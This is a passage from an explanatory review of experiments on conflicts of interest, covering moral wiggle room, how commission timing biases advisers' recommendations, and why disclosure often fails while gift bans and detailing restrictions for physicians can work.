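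The managers' optimism could have come from their pay, from working among other optimists, or from the same rising prices that misled ordinary buyers. Their house purchases would look the same in each case. Researchers who want to find out whether pay produces such beliefs need to randomly assign some people to earn a commission and others not to, then compare what the two groups come to believe about the same investment.

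## How ambiguity lets advisers favour their own pay

Economists have run experiments in which some advisers earn a commission and others don't, or in which all of them earn one but learn of it at different times. These experiments grew out of research on whether people who share money fairly care about the other person or mainly want to feel fair.

### Choosing not to know

In the basic game, one player, called the dictator, divides money with a stranger. Option A gives the dictator $6 and the stranger $1. Option B gives each of them $5. Most dictators choose B, which looks like generosity.

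In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) hid the stranger's payoff from the dictators. The dictators still knew that option A paid them a dollar more than option B, but they didn't know which of two equally likely versions of the game they were playing.

| | Version 1: interests conflict | Version 2: interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the dictator, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the dictator, $5 for the stranger |
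| Option B | $5 for the dictator, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the dictator, $1 for the stranger |

Dictators could find out which version it was by clicking a button, at no cost. A dictator who clicks and always picks the better option for the stranger earns $5.50 on average and leaves the stranger $5. One who takes A without clicking earns $6 and leaves the stranger an average of $3, so staying ignorant gains the dictator 50 cents and costs the stranger $2. But the stranger's average is also $3 if the dictator picks B without clicking, so a dictator who hasn't looked can truthfully say that A seemed no worse for the stranger than B.

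Many dictators didn't click to see the other player's payoff, and they behaved significantly less generously than dictators who could see both payoffs from the start. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people share fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. The researchers call the uncertainty "moral wiggle room" because it lets people act selfishly and still think themselves fair.

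Sharing a decision has a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the paper, describes a version in which two dictators choose at the same time and the stranger loses only if both choose selfishly. Each dictator was much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone, since nobody could single out either one for blame.

Later studies have supported the hidden-payoff result. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original paper, repeated the experiment double-blind with controls for other explanations and confirmed the finding. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. It found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, and that altruistic behaviour fell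 by 15.6 percentage points.

These two figures suggest that most of the people who chose ignorance would have been selfish anyway. If 40 people in a hundred don't look, and about 16 fewer behave generously, then roughly 24 of the 40 would have been selfish even if they had known the facts. The other 16 would have been fair if someone had told them. This rough calculation assumes that the option to stay ignorant doesn't affect the people who look.

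### Reading unclear odds in one's own favour

Professionals often can't avoid the evidence, but they may still have to interpret the unclear parts. Haisley and Weber (2010) studied this with a dictator game in which the selfish option left the other player with a lottery. Dictators who didn't know the lottery's odds chose the selfish option more often than those who did.

Suppose the other player wins by drawing a red chip from a bag of red and blue ones. A dictator who knows that half the chips are red also knows that the other player has an even chance. If nobody knows the mix, a dictator who wants the extra money can assume that most are red. When people bet for themselves, they usually prefer known odds to unknown ones. A dictator who treated the other player's money as carefully as their own should therefore have been more reluctant, not less, to leave that player with the unknown odds.

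The auditors who read "reasonably estimated" in opposite ways had the same kind of freedom. So did the forensic experts who showed more bias on the more subjective of two risk scales.

### Learning of the commission before or after the evidence

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen, 2020) extended this research from dictator games to advisers. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client, and one of the two carried a commission. Those who learned of the commission before judging the investments favoured the one that carried it more than those who learned afterwards. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where Saccardo works, advisers want to keep seeing themselves as ethical but may deceive themselves about whether they are behaving ethically in order to earn the money.

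*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) used a similar game in online experiments with 9,323 advisers. Each product is an urn of five balls, and one ball drawn at random determines the client's payment.

- Product A has three $2 balls and two $0 balls, so it is worth $1.20 on average.
- Product B depends on a coin toss. If its quality is high it has four $2 balls and is worth $1.60. If its quality is low it has two and is worth $0.80.

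Before seeing any evidence, B is worth (½ × $1.60) + (½ × $0.80) = $1.20, exactly the same as A. The adviser then sees one ball drawn from B. A $0 ball is three times as likely to come from a low-quality urn as from a high-quality one, so the chance of low quality rises from 50% to 75% and B's value falls to

(¼ × $1.60) + (¾ × $0.80) = $1.00.

The honest recommendation is now A. After a $2 ball, the same calculation puts B at about $1.33, and the honest recommendation is B.

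The adviser earns a 15-cent commission for recommending one of the products. If the commission is on B and the ball is worth $0, the adviser's interest conflicts with the client's. But an adviser who ignores the ball can still regard the two products as equally good and recommend the one that earns the commission with a clear conscience.

In the first experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia randomly chose whether advisers learned of the commission before or after seeing the ball.

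| Advisers who recommended the paid product | Commission first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Ball conflicts with the commission | 79% | 62% |
| Ball agrees with the commission | 89% | 86% |

The 17-point gap in the conflict cases would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 3-point gap in the other cases could easily be due to chance.

When they made their recommendation, all the advisers knew about the commission, had the same evidence and had the same 15 cents at stake. An adviser who simply wanted the money would recommend the paid product in either order. The gap must come from advisers whose recommendation depended on whether they learned of the commission before or after considering the ball. This resembles the motorcycle experiments, which varied when people learned their role, but advisers, unlike litigants, are supposed to be impartial.

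The order explains only part of the problem. Even among advisers who saw the evidence first, 62% recommended the paid product against the evidence. Some were probably being openly greedy, and some had misunderstood the odds. Advisers also made mistakes that cost them money, as 16% recommended A even when both the ball and the commission favoured B. Others may have reinterpreted the ball once they learned of the commission. The 17 points are best read as the part of the bias that changing the order removed, not as the total amount of self-deception.

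In an additional test, advisers saw the ball and the commission on the same screen, and behaved much like those who had learned of the commission first. Learning the commission first is more realistic, because a financial adviser usually knows what a type of fund pays before opening the brochure for a new one.

### Advisers who choose what to see first

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let advisers choose the order. Some of them said they worked in finance, insurance or legal services. In two versions, choosing one of the orders cost 5 cents, a third of the commission.

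| | Chose commission first | Chose evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and legal workers, free choice | 45% | 55% |
| General online sample, free choice | 55% | 45% |
| General sample, commission first costs 5 cents | 41% | 59% |
| General sample, evidence first costs 5 cents | 70% | 30% |

Most advisers cared enough about the order to pay for it, with 30% paying to see the evidence first and 41% paying to see the commission first. Advisers who had behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want the commission first. Advisers who preferred the evidence first were also more willing to keep the commission hidden until after they had made a recommendation (about 55%, compared with about 31% of the others).

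When asked why, 53% of the finance and legal workers who chose to see the evidence first said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 7% of those who chose to see the commission first. One adviser preferred to learn about the commission later "so that I wasn't tempted to make a decision out of greed".

Advisers saw the commission and the evidence in the order they wanted only three-quarters of the time, which helps separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose each one. Among advisers who got their preferred order, those who had wanted to see the commission first were 19.5 percentage points more likely to recommend the paid product than those who had wanted to see the evidence first. There was no such difference among advisers who got the opposite order.

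Advisers who asked to see the commission first were about 10 points less likely to recommend the paid product if the researchers showed them the evidence first instead. This is surprising, because these advisers seem to have already decided to take the money, so the order shouldn't matter to them. Some people evidently want to act selfishly but find it harder after looking at the evidence with an open mind. The order also mattered for advisers who wanted to be honest. Those who asked to see the evidence first were 9 points less likely to recommend the paid product if they got to do so than if they didn't.

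Outsiders seem to expect the effect too. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked other participants to choose whether an adviser saw the evidence or learned about the commission first. They paid some of these participants when the adviser recommended the product that carried the commission, and others when the adviser recommended the better product. Participants were more likely to show the adviser the evidence first when their own pay depended on good advice. A sales manager could presumably anticipate the effect too, and tell staff about the commission first.

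### What the advisers believed

To check whether advisers had deceived themselves, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked them how likely B was to be of low quality, and paid 15 cents for an answer in the correct range. They compared the answers with the correct calculation on a scale from 0, if an adviser ignored the ball, to 1, if the adviser took full account of it. Among advisers who got their preferred order, the average response was 0.38 when the ball agreed with the commission and 0.31 when it conflicted.

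The difference is statistically significant but small. After a $0 ball, an adviser should raise the chance of low quality from 50% to 75%. Converted into percentages, the advisers' responses correspond to about 60% when the ball agreed with the commission and 58% when it conflicted, so both groups gave far too little weight to the ball.

The order in which advisers saw the commission and the evidence also had a small effect on their beliefs. Advisers who chose to see the commission first and got their choice responded less to balls that conflicted with it than those who chose and got the evidence first. But they also responded less to balls that agreed with the commission, which looks at least partly like ordinary inattention. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia describe the evidence that advisers used the order to suppress unwelcome balls as "suggestive, though weak".

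A two-point shift in average belief can't easily explain a gap of nearly 20 points in recommendations. The small average shift may reflect a minority of advisers who ignored the ball entirely and so saw no difference between the products. Advisers may also have changed their minds about something the researchers didn't measure, such as whether recommending the worse product was wrong. So the evidence that order changes advice is much stronger than the evidence about how it does so.

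### Bias after the commission ends

Every adviser in the Canadian data had earned commissions, so there was no commission-free group to compare them with. In *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, Chen and Gesche (2016) created such a group in a laboratory.

In one experiment, advisers recommended one of three investments to a client who didn't know the odds. The riskiest was so unattractive that only someone who enjoys risk should want it. The researchers offered one group of advisers a small bonus for recommending it and offered the other group nothing. Afterwards, with no bonus on offer, all the advisers picked an investment for themselves and advised a second client.

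| Chose or recommended the riskiest investment | Earlier bonus | Never a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| For the first client | About half | 4% |
| For themselves | Almost three times as many as without a bonus | Slightly under 10% |
| For the second client | 30% | Almost none |

About half of the bonus's effect on recommendations remained after it was removed. Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, attribute this to self-image. An adviser who recommended the risky investment for the bonus and then picks a safer one has to admit that the money influenced the first recommendation. Picking the risky one again lets the adviser keep believing that it was a good choice all along.

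This explanation fits the results, but so do others. Some advisers may have repeated their first answer to save effort or to look consistent to the researchers. Others may have taken the bonus as a hint that the risky investment had some merit. Still, the choices advisers made for themselves are hard to dismiss, because an adviser who chose badly for the sake of appearances could expect less satisfaction from their own money.

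The experiment also shows that biased advisers can differ in whether they would follow their own advice. About half recommended the risky investment, which earned them a bonus, but fewer than 30% chose it for themselves. At least two-fifths of those who recommended it must therefore have preferred something else for their own money, which looks like deliberately biased advice. The rest chose the risky investment for themselves too. A few of them would have liked it anyway, but the comparison with the control group suggests that the bonus changed what most of them chose.

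Commissions can therefore lead advisers to buy for themselves what they sell to clients, as the Canadian advisers did. But a single laboratory session can't show whether such an effect lasts for years. Chen and Gesche suggest it might be stronger after a long career on commission, but they didn't test this.

### When bias is likely to grow

The experiments point to four features of a job that make financial bias more likely. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

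1. **Vague standards.** People favour themselves more when the facts or rules allow more than one reading. This has the broadest support, from dictators facing unknown odds to practising auditors and forensic experts.
2. **Discretion over what to look at.** When people can skip information about the harm they may do, many skip it. An auditor who decides which contracts to read, or a physician who decides which drug trials to look up, has the same freedom. The meta-analysis makes this finding very solid for simple games, but a professional has a duty to look and may have to explain later why they didn't.
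3. **Learning one's stake first.** Advisers who know what they will earn before they judge the evidence give more self-serving advice. Random assignment makes the causal claim strong, and the original finding and the later experiments agree.
4. **Slow feedback.** An adviser who sees a client lose money the next day has to account for it, while one who waits ten years can blame the market. This is plausible, but none of these experiments compared quick feedback with slow feedback. The Canadian advisers kept their beliefs despite years of poor returns on their own money, so feedback may also need to be clear enough that nobody can explain it away.

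Colleagues probably matter as well. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical discussion of the experiments, argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. An adviser in a sales office may only have to repeat what everyone there already thinks, instead of coming up with an excuse as an adviser alone at a computer must.

### Small stakes and anonymous clients

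Results from a 15-cent commission may not apply to professionals who earn thousands. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised all the payments tenfold and a hundredfold in two further tests and found no significant change in the effect of order. This is reassuring, but only 110 advisers took part in the hundredfold version, too few to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

The harm to clients was also tiny. Recommending B after a $0 ball cost a client 20 cents on average, and in most of the experiments the researchers matched only one adviser in ten with a client. Since 84% of clients followed the advice, an adviser could expect to do less than 2 cents of harm in return for a guaranteed 15 cents. Someone who took the money may have thought the harm was too small to matter. The small harm probably inflates the overall rate of self-serving advice, but it explains the gap between the two orders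 less well, because it was the same in both.

The clients were strangers the advisers would never meet. A real client can complain, sue or leave, and an adviser who knows a client's family may be more careful with their savings. But a real adviser also has a career and an employer's approval at stake, as well as the commission. The finance and legal workers in the sample responded to the order much as the other participants did, although the researchers couldn't verify where they worked.

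### People who know that they are looking away

Choices to avoid information are the hardest results to reconcile with unconscious bias. Someone who declines to click a free button that reveals information knows the button is there. Advisers who pay to see their commission first may also know what they are doing. One wanted to see it early to be "less tempted by the randomized drawing of product B", that is, by the evidence.

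When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cut the commission to 1 cent, 13% of advisers still paid 5 cents to see the commission first, which can't have been profitable. Curiosity or carelessness may therefore explain up to a third of the 41% who paid when the commission was 15 cents. Doubling the commission to 30 cents raised the share who paid only to 44%.

The others are hard to classify as either unaware of their bias or deliberately shading their advice. They took a step that made the bias easier, but someone who has avoided the evidence can sincerely believe that the product is fine. A dictator who doesn't click, for example, doesn't know whether the stranger lost $4. Paying such a person to state their beliefs accurately wouldn't reveal the bias, because they made the conscious choice earlier, when they decided what to look at.

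## Disclosure, training and warnings

Regulators often allow a payment to continue but require the professional to disclose it. American companies publish what they pay their auditors for other services, and drug makers report what they give physicians. In theory, a client who knows about the payment can allow for it. Cain argues in the doctoral dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this works only if the client can tell how much the payment has changed the advice and can correct for it, and if the disclosure does no harm of its own.

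### The jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested these conditions in an experiment with 147 students, whom they assigned to be either advisers or estimators. The estimators had to value six jars of coins, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for each jar, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

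An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted the estimator to be right. The other advisers earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. In half of these conflict cases, the estimator saw a note under the advice about how the adviser earned money. All the advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy.

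| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4.00. It also made estimators more sceptical. Their guesses were $3.35 below the advice when the conflict was hidden and $6.02 below it when it was disclosed. This gap grew by $2.67, which was less than the $4.00 increase in the advice, so their guesses still rose by $1.33.

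The increases in scepticism and in the guesses could be due to chance. The increase in the estimators' errors was statistically significant, and their loss of earnings was just short of significant (*p* = 0.052).

The jars held $18.16 on average, and the guesses of the estimators who knew about the conflict averaged almost exactly that. They lost money because they guessed too high on some jars and too low on others. The result is harder to interpret because almost everyone undervalued the coins, and inflated advice partly corrected this. Cain and colleagues therefore also measured errors against the private estimates of the advisers without a conflict, and the estimators who knew about the conflict again did worst.

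A second experiment, with 261 participants, used local houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser kept the same client for four rounds and so had a reputation to protect. Advisers without a conflict suggested a price of about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000.

### Why disclosure made the advice worse

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) proposes two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading clients who have been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it.

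Clients discount the advice too little. They have to guess how much the payment changed it, and anchoring pulls their estimates towards the adviser's number. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings made no detectable difference.

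The private estimates in the coin experiment show that much of the bias was deliberate. On average, advisers who disclosed a conflict recommended $7.10 more than they privately thought the jar was worth. Their private estimates were slightly higher than those of advisers without a conflict, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a physician who sincerely believes in a drug, because such a physician has no guilt for a disclosure to relieve and no plan to exaggerate.

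### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make it awkward for a client to refuse advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had members of the public choose between two lotteries in front of an adviser they had just met. Nearly everyone in an earlier test preferred the prizes in lottery A, but the adviser could win a prize only if the participant chose lottery B.

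Without disclosure, 42% of people chose B. When the adviser disclosed the conflict in a handwritten note, 76% did. The advisers' recommendations did not differ significantly between the two groups, so worse advice probably doesn't explain the change. People who received the note trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable rejecting it. They seem to have read "I gain if you choose B" as a request for a favour. When the top prize was $50, 30% chose B without disclosure and 75% chose it with disclosure.

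The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In a third experiment, 75% chose B after the adviser disclosed it, compared with 53% when people read about it in their own instructions. This experiment had no group without disclosure, so it doesn't show that disclosure by a third party is better than none. Sah and colleagues also found less pressure when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

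Everyone in these three experiments could see the prizes, so choosing B was partly a small favor to a stranger. A patient deciding about surgery may be less willing to do the physician a favor, but the two have an established relationship. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by the same three researchers, describes a related worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation.

In some cases disclosure even increases trust. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, though less so when they thought about it carefully. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain suggest that patients may assume that a physician paid by a drug company must be an expert on its drugs.

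### Replications and second opinions

Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019, and advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict. According to a database of replications that covers Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper, the effects on clients' estimates were weak or absent in both the original experiment and Sah's. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms clients.

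The moral licensing explanation for why disclosure worsens advice is less secure. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failed attempts, one with 940 participants, to reproduce a related finding that people behave less generously after writing about their own good qualities. Writing about one's good qualities is different from giving a warning, so these failures don't refute the licensing explanation, but strategic exaggeration could explain the worse advice without it.

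*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the clients' half of the coin task online, using the average advice from the original experiment. Participants' errors, measured against unbiased advisers' valuations, averaged $4.85 when the conflict was hidden and $6.49 when it was disclosed. Because the second group was deliberately given worse advice, the result confirms that clients fail to undo the extra bias, but not that the warning itself misled them.

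Participants with no adviser missed the true value by $11.65, so ignoring a biased expert can leave a client worse off. Robertson expects disclosure to help mainly where advisers know little more than their clients, as when a stockbroker picks shares. Disclosure also improved participants' guesses when they had access to an unbiased adviser. In one of the 2011 experiments, Cain and colleagues likewise found that clients discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. But Robertson's participants were poor judges of when they needed a second opinion, so offering one may not be enough.

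Even experts don't necessarily take a disclosed conflict of interest into account. Robertson cites a 2010 experiment in which Silverman and colleagues gave physicians summaries of research on a new drug, some of which disclosed a conflict of interest. The disclosures did not significantly affect how likely the physicians were to prescribe the drug.

### When disclosure improved advice

Advisers in the coin experiment couldn't refuse the payment, but a physician can refuse a lunch. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether being able to refuse matters. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while clients saw only a small part of it. Clients earned money for guessing the number accurately, and advisers with a conflict earned money when clients guessed too high. Every adviser had the conflict in one experiment, but in the next, advisers could choose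 to be paid for the client's accuracy instead.

| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict unavoidable** | | |
| Average exaggeration in advice | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Clients within 10 dots of the answer | 27.5% | 13% |
| **Conflict avoidable** | | |
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration in advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Clients within 10 dots of the answer | 14% | 35% |

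Disclosure worked in the second experiment mainly because fewer advisers took the conflicted pay. Among those who took it, disclosure made no significant difference to the advice. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons, and on average they earned less than those who accepted. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure. Clients learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which made the silence look suspicious.

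Penalties can also help. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let some investors pay to punish an adviser for bad advice, though the investors recovered nothing. Disclosure alone didn't worsen the advice, but it didn't improve it enough either. Disclosure combined with the threat of punishment reduced the bias markedly.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that favourable results like this depend on lies that are unrealistically easy to identify. In Church and Kuang's experiment, bad advice always brought a penalty if the investor requested one. In Koch and Schmidt's, advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, and many gave advice outside it, which the clients' feedback then exposed. A patient rarely gets such clear proof, because a treatment may fail through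 the physician's bias or through bad luck.

This is a strong objection, but much the same problem affects the experiments in which disclosure backfired. Advisers in the coin experiment also recommended values they didn't believe, and those in the dot experiment knew the exact answer. Cain and Banker reply that coin advisers could plausibly deny lying. That makes the coin experiment more realistic for clients, but the experiment still doesn't show how disclosure affects an adviser who is sincerely biased. The best argument for disclosure may be that it persuades people to refuse the payment, which prevents both deliberate and unconscious bias.

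### Public records of payments to physicians

A public database has two advantages over the laboratory disclosures. Physicians don't have to raise the subject with their patients, so patients should feel less pressure to agree to what they recommend. Physicians can also avoid an entry by declining the payment. The evidence on what public records have achieved is limited and mixed.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises three studies. Guo and Sriram (2017) found that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. According to Guo and colleagues (2017), the 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues (2019) similarly found that, in states that made payments public, payments fell for physicians who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had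 accepted more.

The split roughly fits the dot experiment if physicians with little to gain decided that a free lunch wasn't worth being listed in a public record. Companies could also have dropped small payments because reporting them was a nuisance. Either way, disclosure seems to have least deterred the physicians with the largest payments, who may have the most influence on colleagues.

The Massachusetts result is puzzling because prescriptions fell for generic as well as branded drugs. If disclosure had only removed a bias towards promoted brands, we would expect some patients to have switched to generics. Physicians may have become more cautious about these drugs in general, which isn't necessarily an improvement, because some patients may have gone without a drug they needed.

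### The bias blind spot

Other remedies try to correct professionals' judgment by teaching them about bias. One obstacle is that people think such lessons apply only to others, a tendency Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named the bias blind spot. They described common biases to people, who rated themselves less susceptible than the average American. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average on various qualities read that people tend to overrate themselves in this way. Most still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

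Medical residents thought much the same about drug promotions, and the agents who valued E-Settle underestimated their own bias. An adviser who feels immune to bias has no reason to correct for it. Even one who accepts that they may be biased doesn't know how much to correct, and could overcorrect.

In experiments, warning people about a bias has often failed to reduce it. Church and Kuang cite a 1981 study by Wetzel, Wilson and Kort in which people forewarned of a bias in judgment still showed it. Telling litigants in the motorcycle case about their bias also had no effect, although listing the weaknesses in their own case helped in some versions. A specific task seems to work better than general advice to be objective. Some finance and legal workers chose to see the evidence before seeing their commission in order to limit bias, which suggests that awareness can help when it leads people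 to change their procedure.

There is very little direct evidence that ethics courses make professional judgment less biased. The most relevant experiments use brief reminders, which are a poor substitute for a course. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that people who had just recalled the Ten Commandments cheated less on a test, but when 25 laboratories later repeated the experiment, they did not find the effect. Sah found that disclosure improved advice when advisers had medicine's rule of putting patients first in mind, but Cain and Banker argue that this shows only a reduction in deliberate lying. A course that teaches people not to cheat may likewise have no effect on those who don't think they are cheating.

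### Rules for one's own profession

The blind spot also affects which remedies professionals will accept, since a rule against a bias looks pointless to people who think they don't have it. Sharek, Schoen and Loewenstein (2012) asked physicians and financial planners about conflict-of-interest rules for both professions, and reported that each group viewed rules for its own profession less favourably than rules for the other. This could be self-serving, but it may also be because professionals know more about the drawbacks of a rule in their own field. A survey of opinions can't easily separate these explanations.

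Disclosure meets less resistance. Cain notes that medical societies disagree about how to handle drug company gifts, but that most have agreed on disclosure. Sah and colleagues point out that disclosure appeals to advisers because it barely disrupts existing arrangements. A profession's support for disclosure is therefore weak evidence that disclosure protects its clients.

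## Bans, rotation and firewalls

A hospital that thinks free lunches bias its physicians can ban the lunches instead of disclosing them. Financial regulators have similarly banned some commissions for advisers. They have also required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of each client every few years, and banks to separate their stock analysts from their dealmakers. Disclosure leaves the payment in place, but these rules change what professionals stand to gain or whom they deal with, so they could reduce unconscious as well as deliberate bias.

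### Hospitals that restricted sales visits

Between 2006 and 2012, some American academic medical centres restricted visits by drug company representatives. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, compared 2,126 physicians at 19 of these centres with 24,593 similar physicians under no such policy. They followed both groups before and after the restrictions began, using 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes.

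Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The restrictions lowered this share by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about a twelfth of the starting level. The average unpromoted drug gained 0.84 points.

Stricter rules seem to have had more effect. Eleven centres limited both gifts and representatives' access to the building, and had a way to enforce these limits. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of them, but at only one of the eight centres with weaker policies. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But a centre that enforces its gift rules may also encourage the use of cheap drugs in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

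Rea (2017) reports in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* that no centre kept representatives out altogether and that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and small gifts. Larkin infers that the gifts themselves influence physicians, since prescribing changed while the sales talks continued. This is some of the best evidence for separating the effects of gifts and sales talks, which payment records can't do. It isn't conclusive, because many centres also limited access, so their physicians probably heard fewer sales talks.

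The centres chose to adopt their policies, and Larkin accepts that the study can't prove the policies caused the change. Antipsychotics were one of the two classes in which promoted drugs showed no significant fall. Anderson, Huskamp and colleagues had already found little effect on this class in *Antipsychotic prescribing* (2015), which followed 2,464 psychiatrists at 101 academic centres from 2008 to 2011. At centres that met at least seven of nine recommended conflict-of-interest rules, the odds of prescribing a heavily promoted antipsychotic fell by 5% relative to centres that never met that many. The odds of prescribing a new or reformulated one rose by 39%, contrary to the rules' aim, though in absolute terms the rise was only about one prescription in a hundred.

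Gift restrictions may have a longer-lasting effect on physicians who encounter them as students. In *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, King, Essick and colleagues (2013) studied graduates of 14 medical schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. They compared physicians who had studied under the restrictions with earlier graduates of the same schools, using matched graduates of other schools as controls. Physicians who had studied under the restrictions had 56% lower odds of choosing a new stimulant over older ones and 75% lower odds of choosing a new antipsychotic. The effect for a new antidepressant was not significant. The estimates are very imprecise (the reduction for the antipsychotic could be anywhere from 15% to 93%), but they suggest that prescribing habits formed under gift restrictions can last after graduation.

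### State limits on gifts

Some American states limit gifts to physicians by law. *Gifts and influence* (King and Bearman, 2017) compared how quickly physicians in different states started prescribing four new psychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2009. The table shows the odds that a physician prescribed each drug at all in a given month of its first year, relative to states with no rules on gifts.

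| Drug | Advantage over older drugs | Gift ban and public disclosure | Gift limits | Reporting to the state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyvanse (stimulant) | Harder to abuse, lasts longer | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cymbalta (antidepressant) | Also treats some kinds of pain | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Invega (antipsychotic) | Little or none | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Pristiq (antidepressant) | Little or none | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

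King and Bearman conclude that bans and limits work better than disclosure alone. They report that gift bans reduced the drugs' market shares by 39% to 83%. Those two figures equal one minus the odds ratios in the first column (0.61 and 0.17), so they may instead describe reductions in the odds of prescribing a drug at all.

These effects are far larger than those at the academic medical centres, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Only Minnesota and Vermont count as states with a ban. Minnesota forbade gifts worth $50 or more a year from one company, while Vermont only required companies to report payments until it banned gifts in 2009, the last year of the data. The laws also mostly predated the drugs, so King and Bearman could not compare the same physicians before and after a ban. Physicians in Minnesota may be slower to adopt expensive new drugs regardless of the ban.

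In the reporting-only states, companies reported their total spending to the state, and the public could not easily see it. The comparison with disclosure is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a public database that names each physician.

A later study, *Industry payments and physicians prescriptions* (2021), found a much weaker effect. It compared Massachusetts, which restricted payments in 2009, with New York, which did not. In New York, a 1% increase in a physician's payments was associated with a 0.01% to 0.04% increase in the amount of medicine prescribed. In Massachusetts, the associated increase was 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points smaller in two of the study's three models and not significantly different in the third.

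### What physicians may lose

In an editorial on the medical centre study, DeJong and Dudley warned that restricting contact with industry also removes a source of education about new drugs, according to Psychiatric News' *Physician Prescribing Changed Following Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing* (2017). They suggested developing other ways to teach physicians about these drugs.

There is some evidence that physicians who see few drug representatives respond more slowly to new information about drugs. Researchers sorted tens of thousands of American physicians by how freely their practices admitted representatives, using a database that drug companies rely on. Physicians who rarely saw representatives took 4.6 times as long to adopt a new diabetes drug as those with medium access. After regulators required a warning about the heart risks of rosiglitazone, an older diabetes drug, they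 also took four times as long to cut back on it as physicians with slightly more access.

Slow adoption isn't always bad, since many new drugs are no better than existing ones. The slow response to a safety warning is harder to excuse. Representatives of rival drugs have an incentive to mention such a warning, so competition between companies may spread bad news as well as good. But practices choose whether to admit representatives, and the ones that refuse may be slower to change for other reasons.

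Colleagues can partly replace the representatives as a source of information about new drugs. King and Bearman found that physicians in states with gift bans learned about a new drug from their peers when it had a real advantage. But the bans did not always favour the more useful drug. Under a ban, the odds of prescribing Vyvanse, which had clear advantages, were lower than the odds of prescribing Invega, which had almost none. The NIH, whose mental health institute funded the medical centre study, called the effect on patients' health an important question for further research.

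Rules also need to be known and enforced. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* cites interviews with clinical researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, in which fewer than half could describe their own institution's policies.

### Bans on advisers' commissions

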